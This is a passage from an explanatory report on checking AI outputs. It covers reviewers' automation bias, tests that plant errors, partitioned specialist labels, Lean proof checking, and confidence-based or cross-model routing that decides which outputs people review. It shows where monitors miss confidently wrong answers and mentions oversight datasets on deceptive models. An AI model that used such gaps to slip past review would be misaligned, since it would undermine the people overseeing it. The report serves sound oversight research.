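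*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) used the same set-up with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and found a more encouraging result. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians received recommendations with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Detection therefore depends partly on what the screen shows, so a test should use the display reviewers will have at work.

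### When reviewers also produce the input

With ultrasound, the person checking the AI also takes the image it analyses, whereas in the experiments on scans and X-rays the researchers supplied the images. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) had 20 operators in Copenhagen scan the same five patients. Eight were medical students, three were junior doctors new to ultrasound, and nine were senior trainees who used it every week. Each operator assessed the nodule, chose an image for Samsung's S-Detect software to analyse, then reassessed the nodule.

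The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who was scanning. It identified the only cancer in 15% of scans. Experts rated the experienced operators' technique 4.3 out of 5 and the students' 2.6, but the software was no more accurate on the experienced operators' images (72.2%) than on the students' (74.4%).

The operators' biopsy decisions did not improve either. Their average accuracy was 69.8% before they saw the software's result and 69.3% afterwards (the paper's abstract says 69.2%). They changed 11 of 90 recommendations, four for the better and seven for the worse. Students made seven of the changes and experienced operators made one. These numbers are too small to show that the software did harm, and five patients are too few to rank the groups.

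Still, a test on saved images would leave out errors that come from the scanning itself. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, then comparing operators by experience. An organisation that recorded only the final decision could not tell whether the AI had corrected a clinician or misled them.

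### When checking is easier than doing

Osano (2026) argues in *Ascertaining Learning* that only some checks are easier than producing the answer, contrary to the common assumption that checking is easier. The paper is about university mathematics students who use AI, but the argument applies to reviewers generally.

Some checks are bounded, which means a student can test an answer quickly without redoing the work. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix *A* is a non-zero vector *v* for which *Av* = *λv* for some number *λ*. Suppose an AI gives (1, 1) as an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (3, 3), which is 3 × (1, 1), so the answer is correct and *λ* = 3. A student can do this with basic arithmetic, even without knowing how to find an eigenvector. Other bounded checks can rule an answer out but not confirm it. Checking that a probability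 is between 0 and 1, for example, would catch an answer of 1.4 but not an incorrect answer of 0.4.

A student doing an unbounded check, such as judging whether a population will grow exponentially or level off, has no such shortcut and has to understand the situation about as well as the person who built the model. Osano also classes checking a proof's validity as unbounded, and argues that checking can take more skill than doing the work, because it is easier to avoid a plausible mistake than to spot one in someone else's work. In research Osano cites, undergraduates judged proofs poorly and sometimes relied on the format and symbols instead of the logic.

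In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, Glickenstein (2026) distinguishes knowing what a proof says from judging whether it works, and suggests that exams ask students to find the flaw in a faulty proof. Glickenstein also cites a study of people improving a chatbot, in which novices did about as well as experts on some simple classification tasks, but experts contributed more when the task required knowledge of the field.

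In the clinic, a nurse can compare a dose in a draft with the patient's medication list, or look up a guideline to see whether it exists. The apixaban check is also well defined, because the dosing rule is published. Deciding whether a patient's chest tightness can wait until next week takes clinical judgement. Omissions can be especially hard to notice, because nothing in the draft shows that a warning is missing.

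The distinction may help explain why the advanced residents resisted wrong estimates much better than the very experienced radiologists. The residents had the findings in writing and could compare the AI's estimate with them, while the radiologists had to interpret the image. But the early residents had the same reports and did badly, presumably because they were less sure what the findings implied.

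Changing the form of the output can sometimes turn an unbounded check into a bounded one. If an AI writes a proof in a formal language, software can check every step, although a mathematician still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. If a draft reply quotes the line of the record it relies on, the nurse can check the quotation but may not know whether a different line matters more.

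A reviewer also has to do the check. The physician in the apixaban case could have looked up the dose but approved it without doing so. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. On a busy day, reviewers may rarely do a check that takes ten minutes, even if anyone could do it.

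Osano also worries that people who hand work to AI will lose the skill needed to check it, or never acquire it. Osano cites a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students, in which a GPT-4 tutor improved results during practice but lowered them in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave only hints did not lower exam results. If reviewers lose skill similarly, their old test results will overstate what they can detect.

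### Testing each group

An organisation can measure detection directly before it assigns anyone to a tier. For the clinic's draft replies, the test could work like this:

1. List the error types. Past corrections and complaints are a good place to start, as are known blind spots. In the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice did particular damage in two cases where the problem was in a part of the X-ray that readers often overlook.
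2. Plant examples. Experts confirm that a set of drafts is correct, then add one error to a copy of each. Each reviewer sees only one version of a draft, and different reviewers see different versions. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used this design, which keeps the harder cases from all ending up among the wrong drafts.
3. Have nurses, pharmacists and physicians judge the drafts blind. They should not know which drafts contain errors or what anyone else decided, but they should have the records and the time that they would have at work.
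4. Record each decision, the fault that the reviewer named, any correction and the time taken. Whoever scores the answers should not know which group a reviewer belongs to.
5. Enter the detections and false alarms in a table of reviewer groups against error types.

The scorers need to separate recognising an error from fixing it, since a nurse who can refer a draft only has to recognise the error. If a draft contains a wrong dose and the nurse objects only to its tone, the scorers should not count the wrong dose as detected.

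The table below shows what the results might look like. The numbers are invented and based on 40 planted errors of each type and 200 correct drafts for each group.

| Type of draft | Nurses | Pharmacists | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose wrong for the patient | 34 of 40 (85%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Invented guideline | 14 of 40 (35%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Urgent symptom overlooked | 30 of 40 (75%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
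| Correct draft (false alarms) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 16 of 200 (8%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

No group is best at detecting every type of error, so the best choice of reviewer depends on how often the model makes each type. Suppose that 80% of its errors are wrong doses and 20% are overlooked symptoms. Pharmacists would detect 84% of all errors (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40%) and physicians 74%. If the proportions were reversed, pharmacists would detect 51% and physicians 86%.

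The false alarms also look less serious in the test than they would be in use, because more than a third of the test drafts contain errors, compared with only 500 of 10,000 drafts in the earlier example. If those 500 errors were spread evenly over the three types, the nurses would detect 65% of them, or 325. They would also flag 15% of the 9,500 correct drafts, or 1,425, so fewer than one in five flagged drafts would contain an error.

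### How many planted errors are enough

The physicians found 28 of the 40 wrong doses, which is 70%, but with another 40 drafts they might do better or worse. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a detection rate *p* measured on *n* planted errors, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 40, this gives 0.68 ± 0.14, or about 55% to 82%. With 112 of 160, which is also 70%, the interval would narrow to about 62% to 77%. A radiologist who got both wrongly advised cases right in the 2021 chest X-ray experiment had a perfect score, but the interval would run from 34% to 100%.

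Differences between groups are uncertain too. Pharmacists' detection rate for wrong doses was 25 percentage points higher than physicians', with an approximate 95% interval of 9 to 41 points, so the clinic could be fairly confident that pharmacists are better at this check. Nurses' rate was 15 points higher than physicians', but the interval runs from −3 to 33, so the clinic would need more drafts to tell whether nurses are better. With 160 drafts per group and the same rates, the interval would be about 6 to 24 points.

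These calculations treat the 40 judgements as independent, but often they won't be. If four physicians judge ten drafts each, one careless physician affects ten results. If judgements by the same physician have a correlation of 0.1, the 40 judgements carry about as much information as 40 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 21 independent ones. The interval for the physicians would then be about 49% to 85%. Adding physicians would help more than giving the same four a longer test.

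Picking the best performers creates another problem, because a high score is partly luck. Yu and colleagues showed how luck can mislead when they measured radiologists' unaided skill and their improvement with AI. When both measurements used the same cases, the weaker radiologists seemed to benefit most, but this pattern largely disappeared when the measurements used separate cases. A clinic that selects reviewers on one set of drafts should therefore estimate their detection rate on another.

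If the clinic plans serial review, the same test can also measure how many of the first reviewer's misses the second reviewer catches, as long as both groups judge the same wrong drafts. Suppose nurses miss 12 of 40 errors and physicians find nine of those 12. That is a detection rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 91%, so the clinic would have to plant many more errors before relying on the estimate.

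Even a large test covers only the errors someone thought to plant. Reviewers may also be more alert when they know they are being tested, or when errors are common. The mammography experiment had wrong suggestions in 30% of its main set, while a good model might make a mistake in one draft in a hundred. The clinic can later check whether reviewers are less alert in routine work by planting a few errors among live drafts.

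## Dividing a check that no single reviewer can complete

In the invented test results, pharmacists caught more wrong doses than any other group, and physicians caught more overlooked symptoms. Neither group could fully check a draft that might contain both kinds of error. An organisation can split the check so that each person judges only what they know. Researchers have a method for doing this when a question has a fixed list of answers, pharmacies split the checking of prescriptions, and mathematicians share the checking of very long proofs with software.

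### Asking each specialist about one answer

Suppose an AI system has to choose the cause of a patient's symptoms from four options, each from a different field of medicine. No single specialist may be able to identify the cause, but a cardiologist can often rule out heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate the system's accuracy from answers like the cardiologist's. The method works like this:

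1. Make each specialist responsible for one of the *K* options.
2. For each question, choose a specialist at random and ask whether their option is the right answer.
3. If the specialist says yes, record that option as the right answer. This is an ordinary label.
4. If the specialist says no, record that option as wrong. This is a complementary label.
5. Compare the AI's answers with the labels.

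Let *A* be the AI's accuracy. Among the questions with a complementary label, let *q* be the share on which the AI avoids the rejected option. When the AI is right, it always avoids the rejected option, because specialists reject only wrong ones. When the AI is wrong, it has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to reject any of these. The AI therefore avoids the rejected option with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). Putting the two cases together gives

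*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1) = (*A* + *K* − 2)/(*K* − 1),

and solving for *A* gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options and *q* = 0.92, the accuracy is 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 0.76. The AI picks the rejected option 8% of the time, but each of its mistakes has only a one in three chance of being that option, so its real error rate is 24%. The correction matters because an AI guessing at random would avoid the rejected option 75% of the time.

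### How many answers the method needs

A complementary label carries less information than an ordinary one. The variance of the estimate is *A*(1 − *A*)/*n*ₒ with *n*ₒ ordinary labels and (*A* + *K* − 2)(1 − *A*)/*n*_c with *n*_c complementary labels. The two are equal when

*n*_c = (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) *n*ₒ.

In the example, 1 + 2/0.76 is about 3.63, so it takes about 363 complementary labels to match 100 ordinary ones.

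To collect 363 rejections, a hospital would have to ask about 484 questions, because a quarter of them, about 121, would go to the specialist responsible for the right answer and produce ordinary labels instead. Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the rejections and the ordinary labels, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. The 484 yes-or-no answers would be about as informative as 221 questions with known answers, and would give the AI's accuracy to within about six percentage points.

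The number of complementary labels needed to match one ordinary label rises steeply when there are many options and the AI is usually wrong. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 71.

### The medical and finance experiments

Yin and colleagues first tried the method on standard benchmarks, where every answer was known. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored 92.7% on a set of medical exam questions. Estimates of that score from 300 complementary labels also averaged 92.7% over three runs, compared with 92.9% from 300 ordinary labels, but the standard deviation was nearly twice as large with complementary labels.

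They then used two datasets in which the options resemble professional fields. In one, the AI had to sort abstracts from medical papers by disease category. In the other, it had to sort Japanese companies' financial reports into 16 industries. For each ordinary label there were *K* − 1 complementary ones, as random assignment would produce on average. The table shows the estimated accuracy, with the average standard deviation within a run in brackets.

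| Dataset | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% (1.0) | 68.8% (1.1) | 69.7% (0.7) |
| Finance, 496 reports | 19.4% (7.1) | 10.8% (16.5) | 18.0% (6.5) |
| Finance, 3,269 reports | 21.7% (2.9) | 26.6% (5.9) | 22.6% (2.6) |

Combining both kinds of label gave the steadiest estimate each time. In the small sample of finance data, however, complementary labels were nearly useless on their own and added little to the ordinary ones. The formula predicts this, since it takes about 71 complementary labels to match one ordinary label, and there were only 15 for each.

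The researchers generated the yes and no answers from the datasets' known labels rather than asking doctors or financial analysts, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but can't show how well real specialists would do. Sorting abstracts by disease is also much easier to divide among specialists than diagnosing a patient whose symptoms fit several diseases.

The labels can also help developers improve an AI system. Yin and colleagues gave them to two programs, ADAS and AFlow, that design AI workflows automatically and keep the ones that score well. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, though the researchers reported only the better of two scoring methods each time, which makes the gains look larger. On the medical abstracts, ADAS produced a workflow that was 67.8% accurate when it used the corrected accuracy and 61.6% when it used *q* itself. On a set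 of hard science questions, *q* led to higher accuracy, 47.2% compared with 42.4%. The correction never changes which of two workflows scores higher on the same labels, so these differences must come from how the program used the numbers, or from chance.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Random assignment goes against how hospitals normally work. A patient with chest pain sees a cardiologist because heart disease is plausible. If specialists mostly reject plausible options, they will reject the AI's wrong answers more often than chance predicts, because the AI's mistakes tend to be plausible too. If the AI is 76% accurate and the rejected option matches half of its mistakes instead of a third, *q* is 0.88 and the estimated accuracy is 64%. If specialists mostly reject far-fetched options, and match only a tenth of the mistakes, the estimate is 93%. Asking only about the AI's low-confidence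 cases would also distort the estimate, because those cases are probably harder.

The method also needs a fixed list with exactly one right answer. If the patient's actual disease is not among the four options, every specialist says no and the AI is always wrong. The AI still avoids the rejected option three times out of four, so the formula gives an accuracy of 25% when the real figure is zero. A draft reply to a patient has no list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended tasks can be recast in this form, such as software debugging, where engineers can each say whether a bug comes from their own component. But some bugs arise only when two components interact, and both engineers might then truthfully say their component works as designed.

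Specialists can also reject the right answer by mistake. Suppose a hospital asks 4,000 four-option questions, and the AI is again 76% accurate. In 3,000 cases, the chosen specialist is responsible for a wrong option and correctly rejects it, and the AI avoids that option in 2,760 of them. In the other 1,000 cases, the specialist is responsible for the right answer but rejects it 10% of the time, which adds 100 incorrect complementary labels. The AI gave the right answer in about 76 of those 100 cases, so it avoids the rejected option in only about 24. The share *q* falls from 0.92 to 2,784/3,100, or about 0.898, and the estimated accuracy falls from 76% to 69%.

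The ordinary labels could reveal the problem. In this example they would still give 76%, and with 4,000 questions a seven-point gap between the two estimates would rarely be due to chance. The gap would remain even if specialists and the AI struggled with the same cases. If the AI was wrong in all 100 of the wrongly rejected cases, the complementary labels would give 77% and the ordinary ones 84%. But specialists may also accept wrong options, which lowers the estimate from the ordinary labels. If they make both kinds of mistake, the two estimates could match and both be too low. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real answers may be biased or uncertain and that specialists' fields may overlap, and they cite existing methods for learning from imperfect complementary labels. A hospital would need to measure its specialists' error rates before it could correct for them.

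Even with perfect specialists, random assignment is a weak safeguard for individual patients. With four options, it exposes only half of the AI's mistakes, because a mistake is caught only if the chosen specialist is responsible for either the AI's answer or the right one. To protect patients, a hospital should ask the specialist responsible for the AI's chosen option. A reliable specialist could then say whether the answer is right, and the share of answers confirmed as right would be the AI's accuracy, without any correction.

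Random assignment does have two advantages. Specialists don't know what the AI chose, so they can't defer to it. Developers can also reuse the labels to test any number of AI systems, whereas questions about one system's choices would be of limited use for testing another.

### Technicians and pharmacists

Pharmacies divide checks by the kind of judgement they require. Under a system called tech-check-tech, a pharmacy technician, instead of a pharmacist, checks whether another technician has filled a prescription correctly. The pharmacist still judges whether the medicine is suitable for the patient. The technician's part is mostly what Osano calls a bounded check, because a technician can compare the drug, strength and quantity with the prescription without knowing why the physician chose them.

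Research generally supports the practice. *Documenting the evolution of the relationship between the pharmacy support workforce* cites a review of studies that found comparable accuracy when technicians did the checking. It also cites Canadian research in which trained technicians recorded hospital patients' medication histories as accurately and completely as pharmacists.

Comparable accuracy is less reassuring if it is measured across all prescriptions, because nearly all of them are correct. If technicians fill five prescriptions in 1,000 wrongly, a checker who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time but catches none of the errors. An organisation that wants to copy the system should therefore compare technicians and pharmacists on the prescriptions that contain errors.

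Technicians also find errors outside dispensing. *Roles and impact of pharmacy technicians on hospital wards* covers 11 studies of medication histories and reconciliation, which means comparing a patient's medication lists for differences. One study reported 629 discrepancies and 860 prescribing errors. Prescribers corrected 96% of the prescribing errors but only 45% of the discrepancies. Some of the remaining discrepancies may have been valid warnings that prescribers overlooked.

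In interviews for *The Hidden Role of Community Pharmacy Technicians in Ensuring Patient Safety*, technicians said they were the first to look at electronic prescriptions and caught most errors while entering the prescriptions. A technician may therefore notice a problem that is formally the pharmacist's job to judge, so even a strict division of duties should let the technician refer it to the pharmacist.

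Dividing a check so that only one reviewer looks for each type of error is risky, because nobody else is likely to catch what that reviewer misses. In the apixaban case, the physician approved 5 mg when the patient needed 2.5 mg. A technician who compares 5 mg tablets with a 5 mg prescription should approve them, so the patient is safe only if the pharmacist catches the wrong dose.

A clinic could divide the review of its AI drafts in the same way. A technician could compare the medicines and doses in a draft with the patient's medication list, while a pharmacist judges whether the doses are suitable. The clinic would also have to assign someone to look for invented guidelines, since such errors do not come up when technicians fill prescriptions.

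### Software and mathematicians

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs precise enough for software to check. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows logically. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that Lean requires every step, however trivial, while proofs for human readers skip many obvious ones.

Axiom Math used Lean to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that Lean's kernel checked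 every logical step.

Checking every step of the published proof exposed mostly minor problems, such as typographical errors, but 34 were more serious. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that a key claim in a 1986 proof by Walter fails for the group PSL₂(49). The project worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to repair the gap with a new theorem.

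The kernel doesn't check whether a statement is the intended one. Rute (2025) gives a small example in a discussion among Lean users. Suppose a proof needs the fact that 1/2 is less than 1, and an AI writes this in Lean as "1/2 < 1". By default, Lean treats 1 and 2 as natural numbers and rounds the quotient down, so 1/2 equals 0. The kernel accepts the theorem, which establishes only that 0 is less than 1.

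Rute points out that this mistake would be discovered later, when the theorem turned out to be useless for the steps that depended on it. No later step would expose a mistake in the final theorem, so a mathematician has to check its statement and the definitions it relies on, but can leave the millions of lines in between to the software.

The amount of work this leaves depends on the theorem. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. AI agents wrote the other statements and proved 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. The agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before working on it, and caught several false ones early. A separate program confirmed that the final statement matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's community library, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks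 Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*.

The statement of the classification is harder to check, because it depends on definitions of 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If one of those definitions included too many groups, Lean could verify a weaker theorem than mathematicians intended.

Physicists faced a similar task after an OpenAI model solved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous mathematical basis for equations that describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five external physicists checked whether the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They could do this without following the whole argument. They declared themselves satisfied 15 days after OpenAI's announcement,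 but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

A reader commenting on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) argues that the demanding human work is now writing down the right statement. The reader expects this work to get less demanding as proofs become easier to produce, because people can revise a statement and try again with little effort.

The software can have faults too. In summer 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, according to Mereja. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A second kernel is therefore a better backup than a second reader who sees the same draft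 and has similar blind spots. But it doesn't help if the statement itself is wrong, because every kernel will check the same statement.

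## Deciding which outputs go to which reviewer

A table of detection rates shows which reviewers are good at which checks, but the organisation still has to decide where each draft goes. The simplest rule is to accept the outputs in which the AI has high confidence and send the rest to people. Two recent experiments tested this rule with real raters and got different results. Other rules compare two models' answers, or divide the outputs among several reviewers by what each does best.

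### Routing by confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested confidence-based routing on fact-checking at Google DeepMind. Three trained fact-checkers judged each of 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written for users in late 2023 and early 2024, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, that the team had trained to search the web for evidence before giving a verdict.

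The routing worked like this:

1. The team ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average.
2. The most common verdict, "accurate" or "inaccurate", became the AI's rating.
3. The share of runs that gave this verdict became the AI's confidence, which could range from 0.5 to 1.
4. If the confidence was above 0.62, the AI's rating stood. Otherwise, the majority verdict of several human raters replaced it.

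For example, if a sentence was labeled accurate in 20 of 33 runs, the confidence was 0.61 and human raters decided whether it was accurate. The raters were 475 crowd workers recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Accuracy on the 280 with low confidence |
|---|---|---|
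| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone (majority) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people on the 280 who saw evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

(An appendix to the paper gives the human majority as 84.7%.)

The whole gain in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% comes from the 280 sentences that went to people. The AI rated about 169 of them correctly, and people about 200. The roughly 30 extra correct ratings are 1.6% of all 1,918 sentences, which matches the gain. People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences the rule sent them.

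The AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, but only 111 of these were among the 280 sent to the raters. The other 125 errors came with higher confidence, so no person saw them. Even if the raters had made no mistakes, the combined accuracy would have been about 93.5%. Raising the threshold would have sent them more of the AI's errors, but also many more sentences that the AI judged more accurately than they did. Above a threshold of about 0.74, the combination was no longer more accurate than the AI alone.

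Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds on these 1,918 sentences, then reported the result on the same sentences. This probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. But a range of thresholds improved results, and 0.62 worked again when the team later collected new ratings of the same sentences.

### What the raters should see

The best result, 91.3%, came when raters saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. The team had compared nine kinds of assistance in separate groups of raters, and only this one significantly improved individual accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. It helped when the AI's verdict was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% unaided) and did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided).

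Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. This is automation bias again, and routing makes it more harmful. The rule picks out sentences that the AI often gets wrong, so a verdict shown with them is unusually likely to mislead raters.

Some of the improvement to 91.3% may have come from practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, because people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join that round. In a third round, where raters had even more practice, unaided individuals got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first. The combined accuracy in the third round was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with the evidence, so the assistance no longer helped. Showing raters everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy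 on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

If an organisation tests its display on new staff, the results may therefore not hold for the same staff six months later. The best threshold may also change as reviewers improve or a new model replaces the old one.

### A broader test

Jain also led a larger project, which Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. It used 3,957 questions from eight datasets related to overseeing AI, such as judging whether a model is being deceptive or an AI agent's plan is unsafe. The 416 raters again came from Prolific, and the most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and people on 62.5%, but they often made different mistakes:

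| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| **AI wrong** | 12.7% | 22.0% |

A perfect router would choose the right answer whenever either source had it, and so reach 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. A real router also makes bad choices. Its accuracy is

The accuracy of the final answers under a routing rule equals the AI's accuracy, plus the share of questions where the rule picks a human answer that corrects the AI, minus the share where it picks a wrong human answer over a correct AI answer.

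In 1,000 questions, people could correct 127 AI errors but would replace 155 correct answers with wrong ones. A router that chose the human answer for half of each group would get about 14 fewer questions right than the AI alone. To match the AI's accuracy, it has to choose the human answer at a rate at least 1.22 times as high in the first group as in the second.

The routers that Shi and colleagues tested rarely achieved this. They tried several measures of the AI's confidence, with and without rescaling, in 260 combinations of dataset, measure, rescaling and human–AI pairing. For each combination, they used the routing rule that did best on the test questions. Even with that advantage, the routers averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the AI and the human alone. In a separate test, a language model that was given only the question and chose between the AI and the human averaged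 1.1 points below the AI, though with eight datasets this could easily be chance.

The confidence measures were too weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. A standard score for this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73, and agreement among the human raters scored 0.64. Rescaling brought confidence closer to actual accuracy but didn't necessarily improve the separation. A model that is right 65% of the time could report 65% confidence on every question and be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for routing.

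Assistance also reduced how much a router could improve accuracy. In one method, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those Sonnet got right. Because people corrected so few of the AI's errors, even a perfect router would have reached only about 72.4%. A second method, in which Gemini broke the task into parts and suggested answers to some of them, had a similar effect. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned raters at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

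### Why the two experiments may differ

Raters in both experiments copied the AI's mistakes when they saw its answers. The results conflict on whether confidence is good enough for routing, and several differences in design could explain this.

Jain and colleagues used an AI trained for a single task and calculated its confidence from up to 50 runs. Most of their sentences were easy for the AI, which was about 92% accurate on those above the confidence threshold. Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so a router could safely leave fewer answers alone. They measured consistency over only five runs and fitted each threshold to combined questions from several datasets, although the same confidence can correspond to different accuracy on different tasks. They also tested their routers on questions not used to set the thresholds, which is the stricter method.

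A clinic that routes one type of draft is closer to the first experiment in this respect. It could reasonably try a confidence rule, but it should set the threshold on one batch of drafts and measure the gain on another. It should also compare the result with whichever performs better alone, the nurses or the AI, because a combination that beats the nurses may still be worse than the AI alone.

The clinic can't predict its own accuracy from either experiment, because both used crowd workers rather than credentialed experts. A pharmacist might correct far more of the AI's dosing errors than a Prolific rater would, which would make routing more valuable. The fact-checking task was also simpler because it had only two possible verdicts, so a rater who rejected "accurate" had given the other answer. A nurse who rejects a draft provides only a complementary label, which rules out that draft without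 supplying the correct one.

### Disagreement between models

Confidence-based routing is weakest when an AI is confidently wrong. A second model might notice some of these errors. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. For each token (a word or part of a word), they record the probability that the second model gave it. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*_T, the disagreement score is

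exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*_T)/*T*).

The score is 2 if the second model gave every token a probability of 0.5, and 100 if it gave every token a probability of 0.01. In one example, a Llama model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A Qwen model assigns "1942" a low probability, so the score is high and the system can send the answer for review. The method doesn't require answers labeled in advance. It uses only the second model's probabilities, so the first can be a commercial model whose probabilities are hidden.

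On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the disagreement score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Models of similar size from different developers worked about as well together as a weak model and a strong one, presumably because they make different mistakes. But on trivia questions, a stronger second model helped. Two models that lack the same facts will rate the same wrong answers as likely. In one pairing with nearly equal accuracy on trivia, the disagreement score did worse than guessing (0.42), while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85.

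The models were all small (at most 8 billion parameters), so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems. But the experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that current models still share gaps. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between the models' errors and people's. A second model is cheaper than a human reviewer, but people were more likely than a second model to be right where the first was wrong.

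The score also penalises unusual wording, which matters more for a draft reply than for a multiple-choice answer because there are many ways to tell a patient the same thing. An alternative is to have the second model write its own answer and compare the two. This takes more compute, but on school-level maths problems it had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for the disagreement score. For draft replies, the comparison could cover only the medicines, doses and recommended actions.

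*Beyond accuracy*, published in November 2026, shows how many errors can remain when answers agree. It used GPT-4o to sort questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared eight configurations that differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning. The configurations did not all choose the same topic on 291 of 1,199 questions. If an organisation used the default configuration and sent only these 291 to reviewers, they would see about 174 labels that differed from those of human coders. They would not see another 191 questions on which all eight configurations agreed on a label that differed from the human one.

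Some of the 191 may not be errors. For example, when an MP asked about a women's refuge in financial crisis, the human coders chose law and crime while three configurations chose social welfare, and both choices are defensible. Still, more than half of the default configuration's disagreements with the human coders would have gone unreviewed.

### How configuration changes what people see

The same experiment tested a rule that flagged outputs for human review if their confidence score was below 0.99. The eight configurations were almost equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%, but the share of outputs the rule flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

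| | Default configuration | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Share flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy on unflagged outputs | 83.6% | 68.7% |

The two configurations are almost equally accurate, but they would send very different numbers of outputs to review. For 1,200 questions, reviewers would receive about 432 outputs from the default configuration, and about 126 labels that differed from the human coding would bypass review. With the configuration that reasoned step by step, reviewers would receive about 11 outputs, and about 372 such labels would bypass review.

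The cause may be technical. The program took its score from the probability of a topic code at one position in the text. When the model reasoned first, that position could come before the final answer, so the score might have little to do with the answer. The result therefore shows that a routing rule can fail without affecting the accuracy figures, but not that reasoning makes models overconfident. No reviewers took part, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have corrected.

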